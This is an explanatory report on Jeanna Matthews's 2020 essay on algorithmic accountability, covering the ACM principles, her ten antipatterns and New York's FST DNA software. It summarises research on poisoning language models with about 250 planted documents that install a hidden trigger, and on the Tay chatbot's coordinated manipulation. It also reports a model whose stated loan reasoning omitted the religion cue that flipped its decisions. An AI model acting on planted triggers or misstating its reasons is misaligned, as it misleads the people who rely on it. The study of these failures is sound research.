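# Jeanna Matthews's "Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles and Pitfalls": Accountability and Transparency in AI

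## The essay and the seven principles behind it

*Patterns and Antipatterns, Principles, and Pitfalls* (2020) is an eight-page essay by Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University, published in *AI Magazine*, the journal of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). It discusses who is accountable when software helps decide whether a person gets a job, a loan, an apartment, medical treatment or a prison sentence, and how outsiders can find out what the software did. Matthews begins with seven principles that two policy councils of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, issued in 2017. She then describes ten "antipatterns", harmful practices that recur in systems already in use, and ends with six things researchers can do.

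Most of the systems Matthews discusses rely on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such a program can absorb any bias in the examples. It can also become a black box, a system whose workings are hidden from the people it affects, because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complex to follow. Matthews argues that developers are well placed to insist that other people be able to investigate what they build, because they know how easily errors occur and how badly a system can work when it is moved from one setting to another.

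### The author and the date

Matthews came to this subject from operating systems and computer security. Her publication list, *Jeanna Matthews' Publications/Presentations*, includes a 1999 Berkeley dissertation on file systems and papers on virtual machines, network attacks and fake Twitter accounts. Two papers from 2004 concern "repeated research", the practice of redoing other people's published experiments, so her insistence that someone other than the maker should test a system goes back to at least 2004.

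By the time of the essay, Matthews was an associate professor, a member of the ACM's Technology Policy Council and chair of its subcommittee on AI and algorithmic accountability. She had spent 2017–2018 as a fellow at Data and Society, a Manhattan research institute, where she co-wrote a primer on algorithmic accountability. In August 2018 she spoke at the hacker conference DEF CON on testing criminal-justice software, which relates to her study of FST, New York City's DNA-matching program. She reuses the talk's title, "You're just complaining because you're guilty", almost word for word in the essay, as the answer a defendant might get to a bug report.

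Matthews was also one of the people behind the seven principles. A short Stanford biography from about the same period, *Jeanna Matthews*, calls her a founding co-chair of the ACM's US subcommittee on algorithmic transparency and accountability, and she lists the January 2017 statement among her publications. The essay is therefore better evidence of what she thought the principles were for than of whether they were the right seven.

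The essay appeared in volume 41, number 1 of the magazine. The contents page for that issue, headed by Smith's *Smart Infrastructure for Future Urban Mobility* (2020), lists the essay and gives 21 April 2020 as the publication date. The page misprints the season as "Spring 2021"; a library record for another piece in the issue, Forbus and Finlayson's *Patrick Henry Winston* (2020), has Spring 2020. The proof on Matthews's Clarkson web page is headed "Winter 2019" and paginated 1 to 8, but the Winter 2019 issue is the previous one, volume 40, number 4, which opens with *Reflections on Successful Research in Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

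*Experiences and Insights for Collaborative Industry–Academic Research in Artificial Intelligence* (Amini, Chen and colleagues, 2020) fills pages 70 to 81, and the next article after Matthews's, Sven Koenig's *What I Wish I Had Known Early in Graduate School but Didn't* (2020), starts on page 90. That leaves eight pages for Matthews's essay, so the citation should read *AI Magazine* 41(1), Spring 2020, pages 82–89. The byline was still correct when the issue appeared, because Clarkson University (2020) announced Matthews's promotion to full professor a month later, on 22 May.

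### What an antipattern is

The word "antipattern" comes from software engineering, where "pattern" came first. Code Critique's *Patterns & Antipatterns*, a teaching page from Michigan Tech, traces the idea of a pattern to Christopher Alexander's "pattern language", in which each pattern describes a recurring problem and a solution that applies in many settings. The book *Design Patterns* collected reliable solutions of this kind for software. According to Wikipedia's *Anti-pattern*, the programmer Andrew Koenig coined "antipattern" in 1995 with that book in mind. A 1998 book, *AntiPatterns*, popularized the term and extended it to software architecture and project management, and later writers applied it to organizations and cultures.

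Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology, *Anti-patterns*, define a pattern as a named, proven approach to a technical problem, with generally positive consequences. An antipattern is also a named approach to a technical problem, but it is merely common, and its consequences are decidedly negative.

That definition explains what the word can add to a list of principles. A principle describes how things should be, and people can breach it without noticing. For example, a team that is short of time might plug in a face-recognition component because it worked well in somebody else's product. The team would think it had solved a problem, and at least in the short term it would have, but nobody would think of the choice as breaking a rule about validation. If the shortcut has a name, a colleague can recognize it in a design meeting and object before the system reaches anybody.

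Matthews uses "antipattern" more loosely than engineers do, to mean "harmful trends". Some of her ten fit the strict sense well: reusing a ready-made system, or judging job applicants by credit score because the score is available, are tempting answers to real problems. A spurious correlation is different, since nobody chooses it. The seventh antipattern, in which vendors resist outside review, differs from the engineering sense in a more important way. A clumsy software design usually hurts the team that has to maintain it, so the team has a reason to learn the name and stop. A vendor that blocks inspection may lose nothing, because the harm falls on the person the software misjudged. Naming the practice will probably not change that vendor's behavior, and Matthews goes on to write a good deal about incentives.

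Laplante, Hoffman and Klein applied the term "antipattern" to AI in *Antipatterns in the Creation of Intelligent Systems* (2007), thirteen years before Matthews's essay. Her reference list does not include their paper.

### The seven principles

The principles began in a working group on AI and algorithmic accountability, which the ACM's US Public Policy Council (USACM) approved in June 2016. The group started work on a statement, and the council published it on 12 January 2017 with a press release, ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017). The ACM's European policy council endorsed the text, and the two councils reissued it jointly on 25 May. ACM SIGAI's *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), a post by the association's special interest group on AI, reprints the joint wording. In September 2017, Simson Garfinkel,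 Matthews and two colleagues explained the principles to the wider profession in a one-page article in *Communications of the ACM*, "Toward Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability", which the essay cites as a source of more detail.

In the order of the statement, and in paraphrase, the seven are:

1. Awareness: everyone with a stake in a system, from owners and designers to users, should know how bias can get into it and what harm that bias can do.
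2. Access and redress: regulators should encourage mechanisms through which people whom a decision has harmed can question it and obtain a remedy.
3. Accountability: institutions should answer for the decisions of the algorithms they use, even if they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms reached them.
4. Explanation: the councils encourage institutions to explain both the procedure an algorithm follows and the particular decisions that come out of it.
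5. Data provenance: builders should keep a description of how they collected the training data and look into the biases that the collecting may have introduced.
6. Auditability: models, algorithms, data and decisions should all leave a record that an auditor can examine when someone suspects harm. The principle does not name who must keep the record.
7. Validation and testing: institutions should test their models rigorously, document the methods and results, and check routinely for discriminatory harm.

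The principles have no legal force. The US council speaks for itself and not necessarily for the whole ACM. Its chair at the time, Stuart Shapiro, said in the ACM's release that following the principles could not guarantee unbiased algorithms but would keep professionals alert to bias and help them reduce it.

The seven principles also differ considerably in strength. Accountability and validation place a duty on institutions, and data provenance places one on builders. The councils only "encourage" explanation. Redress is weaker still, because the principle is only that regulators should encourage others to adopt mechanisms for it. Someone denied a loan by a bank's software gets no claim against the bank from this. The third and fourth principles make more sense together. An institution may use a system that it cannot fully explain, but it may not use the system's opacity as an excuse when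 things go wrong.

Matthews reproduces the principles almost verbatim, with some cuts. The essay omits two sentences from the joint text that ACM SIGAI reprints, one stressing explanation in public policy contexts and one encouraging institutions to publish their test results. It also omits two sentences on data provenance. The first recommends public scrutiny of training data, and the second says that privacy, trade secrets or the risk that people will game a system can justify limiting access to "qualified and authorized individuals". All four sentences are also missing from the author's manuscript, *Patterns and Anti-Patterns, Principles and Pitfalls*, so the cuts appear to be Matthews's own rather than a copy editor's.

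Matthews probably dropped the trade-secret exception to save space. She is hard on trade-secret claims a few pages later, but she also cut the sentences about public scrutiny and published results, which would have helped her case. Those two sentences were the only places where the 2017 councils expressly favored opening data or test results to the public. Without them, a vendor could record and test everything, show none of it to outsiders and still claim to comply with most of the list.

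### Oversight first, ethics second

Matthews intends the seven principles to make human oversight possible, not to serve as a code of ethics. They should let people inspect a system and compare it with whatever specific ethical standard they hold. She explains in the essay's first note that she considers ethical discussion essential, but that it means weighing the well-being of individuals against that of society, or even of the earth and other living things, and cultures rank these differently when they conflict.

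The argument has some force. Suppose two countries disagree about whether hiring software should pick the candidates with the strongest records or also correct for past exclusion. Both need to know what the software weighs to tell whether it meets their standard, and they can agree on record-keeping even if they disagree about justice.

The separation is not complete, though. Under the seventh principle, institutions should test for discriminatory harm, which requires them to define it. They could, for example, test for equal selection rates across groups or for equal error rates, and choosing between them is an ethical decision. Matthews later directs readers to the ACM's code of ethics and to the Toronto Declaration, a 2018 human-rights statement on machine learning from Amnesty International and Access Now. Oversight can also succeed and still leave a bad rule in place, as when an agency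 documents, explains and tests a system that applies a cruel policy exactly as written. Matthews comes close to acknowledging this in her tenth antipattern, transparency without accountability.

### The ten antipatterns

Matthews introduces the antipatterns as what goes wrong when developers don't follow the principles, but she never says which antipattern goes with which principle. The pairings below are therefore this report's interpretation, and several entries would fit under two or three headings. The numbers come from her manuscript; the proof omits them.

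| No. | Antipattern | Principle mainly breached | Reason for the pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning from the past without remembering the context | Awareness | Users take a record of past injustice for a neutral guide |
| 2 | Making spurious correlations | Explanation | Reviewers miss the error unless they can see what drove the result |
| 3 | Learning from humans without remembering the possibility of malicious training | Data provenance | Nobody has asked who supplied the examples, or why |
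| 4 | Reusing long pipelines of systems in unanticipated contexts | Validation and testing | Tests from the first setting say little about the second |
| 5 | Using inaccurate data | Access and redress | People cannot see or correct the records about them |
| 6 | Using data you have rather than data you need; also, missing cases in the data you have | Validation and testing | Good average performance hides an untested stand-in or a rare case |
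| 7 | Aggressively resisting review | Auditability | Records are useless to an auditor who may not see them |
| 8 | Failing to measure the social impact of deployed systems | Validation and testing | Testing stops at launch, before much of the harm appears |
| 9 | Inappropriately defining the role and responsibility of humans in the decision-making process | Accountability | Staff blame the computer, or take the blame for it |
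| 10 | Providing transparency without specifying accountability | Accountability | People can see the flaw and nobody has to fix it |

Number 7 fits least well. The auditability principle calls for records but doesn't specify who may read them, so a secretive vendor violates its purpose more clearly than its wording. Third-party review, meaning inspection or testing by someone other than the developer or the buyer, is largely Matthews's addition to the 2017 list.

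### The missing patterns, and the reader she had in mind

The essay names no patterns, although its title includes the word and its abstract mentions shifting the balance toward "more positive ones". It offers seven principles and six recommended actions, but these are not patterns in the engineers' sense of proven solutions to stated problems. The closest are techniques that Matthews mentions in passing, such as "Datasheets for Datasets", which proposes a standard summary of when, where and how a set of training data was put together and what uses suit it. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) later gathered positive patterns, which its subtitle describes as a collection of best practices for AI governance and engineering.

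Matthews writes for her own profession. The essay's "we" refers to the builders of AI systems, and the closing list is for "scientists and researchers". But the principles are mostly directed at institutions and regulators, and only those on awareness and data provenance explicitly mention designers or builders. A developer who reads both halves learns what a hospital or a court should do and then what a researcher might do, but has to work out the connection alone.

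Matthews concedes part of this in her second note, where she writes that researchers, system developers, deployers, policymakers and citizens differ in how much they can influence. She encourages all of them to consider what they can do, but does not explore what is possible in each role. The omission matters most for the antipatterns that developers do not control. A researcher can write a datasheet, for example, but usually cannot rewrite a vendor's license terms or decide how much freedom a judge has to overrule a risk score.

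## Faults in what a system learns and where it is reused

Matthews's first six antipatterns all concern a mismatch between a system's data and the task people use it for. They overlap, but are easiest to tell apart by what would fix them. For example, adding a few well-chosen photographs might fix a model that relies on an incidental detail in its training pictures, but more records of the same kind will not fix a model that has learned to repeat past injustice.

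### Learning from the past without its context

A developer who wants software to spot good job candidates may train it on records of people who have done the job well. If most of those people were men, the model can learn to treat being male, or anything that goes with being male, as a qualification. The records may be accurate, but they don't show why they include so few women.

Matthews's main example is a recruiting engine that Amazon built for its own use. In her account, which relies on a 2018 Reuters report, the engine marked down graduates of women's colleges and résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain", and Amazon scrapped it. Leaving out the gender column does not prevent such bias, because other recorded features can act as proxies, or stand-ins, for gender. For example, listing softball rather than baseball on a résumé hints at gender. Similarly, a zip code can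 stand in for race, and shopping habits for a medical condition.

A model can also exaggerate the pattern it learns. Matthews cites *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a system to label photographs with an activity and with the person or object in each role. Matthews repeats from the abstract that cooking was "over 33 percent more likely" to involve women than men in the training images, and that the trained model raised the disparity to 68 percent.

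Men were the cooks in 33 percent of the training images of cooking, and women in the rest. In the model's predictions for new images, men's share fell to 16 percent and women's rose to 84. The essay's percentages are the gaps between these shares, in percentage points, which were about 33 in the training images (67 minus 33, allowing for rounding) and 68 in the predictions (84 minus 16). Read literally, the first figure would mean about four women for every three men, but women were twice as common as men in the training images and more than five times as common in the predictions.

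The likely cause is how the model guesses when it is unsure. Suppose a photograph shows the stove clearly but the cook poorly. "Woman" is the better guess, since two-thirds of the cooks in the training data were women. A model that always makes the better guess will label nearly all of these cooks as women, so the share of cooks it labels as women will exceed two-thirds.

But cooking is an extreme case. Zhao and colleagues measure an activity's bias toward women as women's share of the images that show either a woman or a man in the role. Amplification is the change in that share between training and prediction. It was about 18 points for cooking, but the average across activities was 5, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. The team then adjusted the predictions to bring each activity's gender ratio closer to its training value. This cut average amplification by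 40.5 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, although men's share of the cooks rose only to 20 percent. Even if the adjustment had fully succeeded, there would still have been two women for every man, because the method was designed to match the training data, not correct it.

Amazon's engine and the image labeler were both biased in the same direction as the old imbalance, but recent language models often aren't. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models from 2025 decide whether to interview candidates, using 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description. They changed only details such as names and pronouns and compared the decisions. Five of the seven models favored women and five favored candidates with Black-sounding names, mostly by 3 to 5 percentage points. The jobs were all in software engineering, and the researchers caution that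 other features of the résumés could affect the apparent direction of the bias. Still, a developer who checked only for bias against women, the fault in Amazon's engine, would have missed these biases.

### Whether to delete race and gender

Matthews relays surprising advice from a 2017 talk by the computer scientist Rich Caruana, who suggested leaving protected attributes such as race and gender in the data while the model learns, then removing what it learned from them. If a model scores résumés by adding up points for each feature, and gender is in the data, much of the penalty for being a woman will appear as points attached to gender, where a developer can see it and set it to zero. If gender is left out, the penalty spreads over colleges, sports and clubs, and the developer can neither measure it nor easily remove it. The method suits models that add up points in this way, whereas a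 large neural network has no single entry for gender to set to zero.

Caruana worried that European privacy law would make this harder. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and certain other matters. It does not list gender, so it would not have stopped Amazon from repairing its engine, but it affects attempts to correct for race.

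The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly addressed this concern. Article 10(5) let providers of "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software, process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the EU replaced that paragraph with Article 4a, which extends the permission to organizations that deploy high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describe bias detection and correction as a substantial public interest, one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows the use of sensitive data.

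The conditions are strict, and the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces them in full. The developer must have no effective alternative, such as synthetic or anonymized data, and must delete the sensitive data once the bias is gone. Caruana's method probably qualifies, because it keeps race in the training data in order to subtract its effect, which is a form of correction. But a developer would have to explain why nothing less intrusive would work. Another condition bars access by other parties, which is hard to reconcile with Matthews's call for third-party review, because an outside auditor looking for racial bias may well need the same data.

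The permission took effect on 27 July 2026, well before the matching duty. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the obligations for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Until then, a vendor of hiring software may use sensitive data to look for bias, but these provisions don't require it to. This gives some weight to the European Disability Forum's complaint, in its *Briefing on the AI Omnibus* (2026), that lawmakers were making sensitive data easier to process instead of placing stronger duties on developers and users. The final text does keep the "strictly necessary" test, which the EU's data protection authorities had asked for in January, as the National Law Review reported.

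### Spurious correlations

The second antipattern is a model's reliance on something that correlates with the right answer without causing it. Unlike the pattern in Amazon's records, which reflected a real fact about who had held the jobs, a spurious pattern is often an accident of data collection and can disappear when the setting changes.

Matthews takes her example from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately built a bad classifier. They trained it on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like. They then used the classifier to test LIME, their tool for explaining individual predictions. LIME varies the input, records how the prediction changes,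 and marks the parts of the image that affected the prediction most.

The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. Each saw ten predictions, two of them wrong. The classifier had mislabeled a wolf without snow and a husky in snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

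Matthews concludes that techniques for explaining a system's output are important for human review. The experiment supports this, but not very strongly. Seventeen of the 27 students distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation. The same students answered the same questions twice, with no comparison group, so some might have noticed the problem on a second look even without the explanation.

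In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a better-controlled version of the wolf experiment with 242 people. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, or none, and then predicted the classifier's answers on new images without explanations. In the last round, people who had seen no explanations were right 63 percent of the time, and people who had seen the best method's heat maps were right 84 percent of the time. Three of the six methods gave a statistically significant improvement. The wolf result therefore holds up, at least where the clue is as obvious as snow.

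But none of the six methods helped on a harder task, in which Colin and colleagues used a standard image classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. A heat map shows which parts of an image the model relied on, but not what it detected there. If the map highlights the ears of both foxes, the viewer still doesn't know which feature of the ears determined the classification.

A reviewer in real life also doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted false clues in training images, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of the youngest patients, and confirmed that the resulting models relied on them. In a study with 200 participants, they asked each person how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely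 not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned only half the groups about possible false clues.

People who saw no explanation gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 4. Unwarned people who saw explanations gave it a 3, which is more cautious but hardly a rejection. The median was as low as 2 only among people who had received the warning and saw a concept-based explanation, which scores how much the model depends on a feature the user has named in advance. Heat maps also raised false alarms, often highlighting the hospital tag in models that did not use it.

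*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a way to score explanation methods when nobody knows the false clue beforehand, and says in its subtitle that some of these methods "may be effective". But a busy reviewer can miss information that an explanation contains. Later work on newer tools is not much more encouraging. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out that unusual model behavior may be clinically valid and merely rare, so a domain expert often has to inspect the cases by hand. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting spurious correlations a significant challenge. It finds promise in sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separately readable features, but mainly for simple clues. They often fail on data unlike the training set.

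A language model's explanation of its decision can seem sensible to a reviewer while omitting a factor that changed the decision. In the loan-approval part of their study, Arcuschin and colleagues found that a sentence about an applicant's religion could change Claude Sonnet 4's decision while the finances stayed the same. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of its responses. It also described the same debt-to-income ratio as prohibitive in one version and acceptable in the other.

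The team discovered this by experiment rather than by reading explanations. One language model proposed features that might matter, the software produced paired applications that differed in one feature, and a statistical test compared the outcomes. When the researchers tested the method on secretly planted biases, it detected 85 percent of them, though it cannot find a bias that the first model never proposes. *SPELUNKA* (2026) does something similar for models that link images and text, without needing a set task or labels. One of its findings was an unwarranted association between "smiling" and "good person".

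Matthews's conclusion is therefore too broad. Explanations help people confirm a suspicion, especially about something visible, but they are a poor way to find a fault that nobody suspects. The systematic testing she recommends elsewhere in the essay is more likely to find such faults.

### Malicious training

In the third antipattern, unlike with spurious correlations, someone supplies bad examples on purpose. Matthews's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft had designed it carefully, stress-tested it and run extensive user studies, but Tay soon produced what Microsoft's Peter Lee called "wildly inappropriate and reprehensible words and images". Matthews says Lee suspected a coordinated attack rather than ordinary users' bad manners.

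Testing with cooperative users shows how a system behaves when people are curious or rude, but it shows little about how the system behaves when a group is trying to find out what it can be made to repeat. If a system keeps learning after release, people are also no longer using the version that the testers approved.

The essay's other example under this heading is a language tool that learned gender stereotypes from Google News articles. It fits less well because no one wrote those articles to mislead a machine, and it belongs with the example of Amazon's engine.

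Developers today train language models on text from the web, where an attacker can plant documents without using the model. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could give a model a hidden trigger. The number hardly changed between a model with 600 million parameters and one with 13 billion, so a bigger training set does not weaken the attack. In those experiments, the trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and more harmful behavior may be harder to plant.

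### Reuse in a new setting

The fourth antipattern can occur even when the training data are sound. A developer takes a system that works in one setting and builds it into a different product without the original builders' knowledge of its limits. Matthews's clearest example is a model for predicting earthquakes that somebody adapted to predict crime. Unlike an earthquake forecast, which has no effect on where earthquakes happen, a crime forecast affects where the police go and therefore whom they arrest.

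In a hypothetical case, two districts, North and South, each have 100 offenses a month, but by chance the police have recorded 12 in North and 10 in South.

1. The model ranks North as riskier, so the department sends an extra patrol there.
2. The patrol notices offenses that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, and North's total rises to 20. South's stays at 10.
3. The department feeds the new records back into the model.
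4. The model now finds twice as much crime in North, and the next extra patrol goes there too.

The real crime rates were equal throughout. The strength of the loop depends on the data. Drug arrests depend heavily on where officers are looking, whereas householders will usually report a burglary whether or not a patrol was nearby. A patrol might also deter crime, which would reduce the number of crimes recorded. These questions don't arise with earthquakes, so tests of the original model could not have answered them.

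Face recognition raises a similar worry about accuracy. Matthews cites *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, for an error rate of 34.7 percent on dark-skinned women against 0.8 percent on light-skinned men. These were the highest rates for each group among three commercial products. The study tested gender classification, in which software labels a face as a man's or a woman's, though Matthews calls the products facial recognition software. Police mostly want to know whether two photographs show the same person, and software makes different errors on that task.

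The US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2019 that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms from Asian developers did not show the gap for Asian faces. This agrees with an older finding in Matthews's essay that software from China, Japan and South Korea recognized East Asian faces better than Caucasian ones. Products have changed a great deal since both studies, so their numbers should not be quoted as current error rates. Buyers need results for the particular product, tested on people and cameras like those they will use it with.

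Reuse can also turn a helpful tool into a harmful one without loss of accuracy. Matthews contrasts looking for signs of mental illness in order to offer care with using them to refuse someone a job. Drawing on Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, she describes the case of Kyle Behm, who could not find work and noticed that a common hiring test resembled the screening tests doctors had used to diagnose his bipolar disorder. His father brought a class-action complaint over the use of such questions by seven companies, including Home Depot and Walgreens. The complaint was an allegation, not a finding. A test that detected mental illness more accurately would have made the problem worse.

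Matthews asks developers to "evangelize the limitations" of what they build. EU law now makes part of this a duty. Under the amended Article 25 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, if someone else converts a company's system to a high-risk use, the company must tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. The duty does not apply if the company has clearly specified that nobody may convert the system in this way. Many vendors will presumably add this prohibition to their terms, and anyone who wants to convert a system will then be responsible for reading them.

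### Inaccurate data

In the fifth antipattern, the record about a person is wrong. Matthews's example, which she notes is not an AI system, is E-Verify, a US government service that employers use to confirm that a new hire may legally work. She writes that between 2006 and 2016, legal workers lost roughly 130,000 jobs because of its errors and had their employment delayed in 580,000 more.

Those figures come from a 2017 post by David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The post's title refers to half a million jobs delayed or lost, but the essay's two figures add up to 710,000, so the 580,000 is probably the total. It would then include the 130,000 lost jobs and about 450,000 that were only delayed. Either way, these are estimates. A legal worker who gives up after a false mismatch looks the same in the records as someone who had no right to work, so an analyst has to multiply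 an error rate from a sample of cases by the number of checks. A small mistake in the rate makes a large difference to the total.

E-Verify had another problem besides bad records. Its first negative answer is tentative and goes to the employer, who is supposed to give the worker a chance to contest it. Matthews cites a 2012 evaluation by the research firm Westat, which found that many employers never did. The right to correct their data was of little use to workers who weren't told about the answer.

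### Data to hand, and cases nobody collected

In the sixth antipattern, the record is accurate but measures something other than what its user wants to know, so correcting it does not help. Matthews again takes the example from O'Neil: an employer has no measure of whether an applicant is responsible, so it uses a credit score because that is easy to get. Unlike the applicant's softball team, a proxy that let in information the employer should have kept out, a credit score is a proxy the employer chooses, often without checking whether it predicts anything about the work.

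A responsible person can have a poor credit score for many reasons, such as a medical bill. Using the scores in hiring also creates a feedback loop. Someone who can't get a job falls behind on payments, the score drops, and the next application goes worse. An employer who checked whether low scores go with poor job performance might even find that they do, partly because earlier rejections had made those applicants' lives harder. Matthews would let people submit other evidence of the quality being judged, which requires a human decision-maker able to weigh it. She makes a related point about courts, citing Ben Green's argument that risk scores draw judges' attention to whatever has been quantified.

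The second fault she puts under this heading is that the training data may contain no examples of some kinds of people or situations. Average accuracy hides this fault, because a system that is right 99 percent of the time could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1 percent of the population. In a 2019 paper with Drew Roselli and Nisha Talagala, Matthews discussed having systems raise a flag when the data they receive in use differ substantially from their training data. That would catch an unfamiliar kind of applicant, but not one who resembles people in the training data and is still misjudged.

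The wolf classifier had this fault too. None of its 20 training photographs showed a husky in snow or a wolf on grass, so the model could not have learned from them that snow was the wrong clue.

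## Resisting outside review: the case of forensic DNA software

The researchers who built the wolf classifier could examine it and publish its faults. Matthews's seventh antipattern, "Aggressively Resisting Review", concerns software whose owner stops other people from doing the same.

Matthews gives a reason to expect faults in such software to last. People tolerate a bug in a phone because they assume other customers will encounter it too and the maker will eventually fix it. In criminal justice, the customer is usually a crime laboratory, while an error may hurt only a defendant, who did not choose the software and cannot switch to another. The laboratory therefore has little reason to demand a repair, unlike the defendant. But secrecy keeps the defendant's experts from finding the error, and a complaint without proof is easy to dismiss.

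The likely reply is "You're just complaining because you're guilty", a phrase from the title of Matthews's DEF CON talk. According to Clarkson University's *Our Work*, she gave the talk with Nathaniel Adams and J. Greco as a guide to adversarial testing, which is testing by people rewarded for finding faults.

The argument assumes that buyers care little about errors that harm other people, but not that anyone acts in bad faith. That assumption is only partly true, because a laboratory suffers if a judge throws out its evidence, and most investigators want to find the right culprit. The argument is strongest for errors that leave no visible sign.

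### Contracts, statutes and trade secrets

Some software licenses contain a "DeWitt clause", which forbids customers from publishing performance tests without the vendor's permission. It is named after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose benchmarks of database programs displeased Oracle in the early 1980s. Matthews also names two US laws that vendors have used against researchers who exposed defects. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act penalizes unauthorized access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act penalizes breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works, including software.

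The first of these statutes is now less of a threat. Matthews cites a 2017 article by Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, who were suing the government so that they could test hiring websites with fake accounts, which the sites' terms of service prohibited. In March 2020 a federal judge ruled in their case that breaking such terms is not a crime under the computer-fraud law. The Supreme Court narrowed the law further in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and in 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But the department defines such research as work on security flaws, which does not clearly include testing for bias.

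Copyright law has changed less. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress renewed an exemption for security research but declined to add one for testing generative AI for bias. A vendor can still sue for breach of contract, and none of these changes gives a researcher a copy of software that its owner won't release.

Owners often justify such refusals by claiming a trade secret. Matthews objects that courts regularly let vendors withhold source code from defense experts, even when a protective order would forbid the experts to share what they see. She thinks intellectual property should reward good ideas and not hide embarrassing results. The 2022 ACM statement also rejects trade secrecy as a reason to prevent third-party testing.

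Her example from outside the courts is Idaho, where a formula set the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. The formula was simple, but it became a black box because the state kept it secret, at first claiming it was a trade secret when people asked why their benefits had dropped. Litigation then forced the state to disclose incorrect input data, problems in internal testing and basic statistical flaws.

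### Five years of refusals in New York

Matthews's main example is FST, a probabilistic genotyping program that New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner (OCME) built to analyze DNA mixtures from two or three people. Such programs estimate how strongly a mixed or degraded sample points to a given person. The market argument applies only loosely to FST because OCME both developed and used it, and no vendor sold it.

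OCME began using FST on cases on 7 April 2011. The next day, FST produced a negative likelihood ratio in a case, which is impossible because the ratio is one probability divided by another. OCME took the program offline at once. In *People v Burrus*, a Brooklyn murder case, Justice Chun (2023) recounts testimony that the error occurred because a programmer making unrelated changes had accidentally deleted a few words of code, and FST was using the wrong rates for "drop-out", the failure of a test to detect DNA that is present.

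OCME restored the code. Adele Mitchell, who helped lead the project, also added a rule that made FST ignore a locus, one of the places on the genome that a DNA test compares, under certain conditions. OCME put the program back into use that summer and did not tell the state commission, which had approved FST, about the rule. OCME had reacted within a day to a plainly impossible answer, but FST reports did not show when the program had ignored a locus, so defendants could not object to it.

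OCME estimates that it used FST in about 1,350 cases over roughly five and a half years. About 50 other jurisdictions, as far away as Bozeman, Montana, also sent it samples. Defense lawyers repeatedly asked for the source code, and OCME refused, even under a protective order. It handed over its validation data in 2012 after litigation, but on paper, so the defense team had to scan and transcribe the pages. OCME shared the program with two outside scientists around 2014, but neither managed to install it.

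The refusals ended with a federal gun case against Kevin Johnson. Police had found two guns, and FST gave likelihood ratios of 156 for one and 66 million for the other. In July 2016, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* (2017), Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that FST's source code was relevant at least to a hearing on whether to admit the expert evidence. She ordered OCME to give the code to the defense under a protective order.

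Adams, an engineer at a forensic consulting firm, did the review and found the undisclosed rule. In an affidavit that remained partly redacted for more than a year, he warned that whether FST behaved correctly "should be seriously questioned". Caproni lifted the order in October 2017 after a motion by ProPublica, which reported the outcome in *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab’s Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence* (2017). OCME did not oppose the motion, but its general counsel wrote that it "continues to stand behind the science". By then, OCME had switched to a commercial program, STRmix, for new samples.

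### How dropping a locus changes the result

A likelihood ratio (LR) is the probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed, divided by its probability if the suspect did not:

LR = Pr(data | suspect contributed) ÷ Pr(data | suspect did not contribute)

An LR above 1 favors the conclusion that the suspect contributed DNA, and an LR below 1 favors the conclusion that he didn't. The LR is not the probability that the suspect contributed, which also depends on the other evidence. The two are easy to confuse. ProPublica, for example, took the LR of 156 in Johnson's case to mean that the DNA was "156 times more likely than not" to include his.

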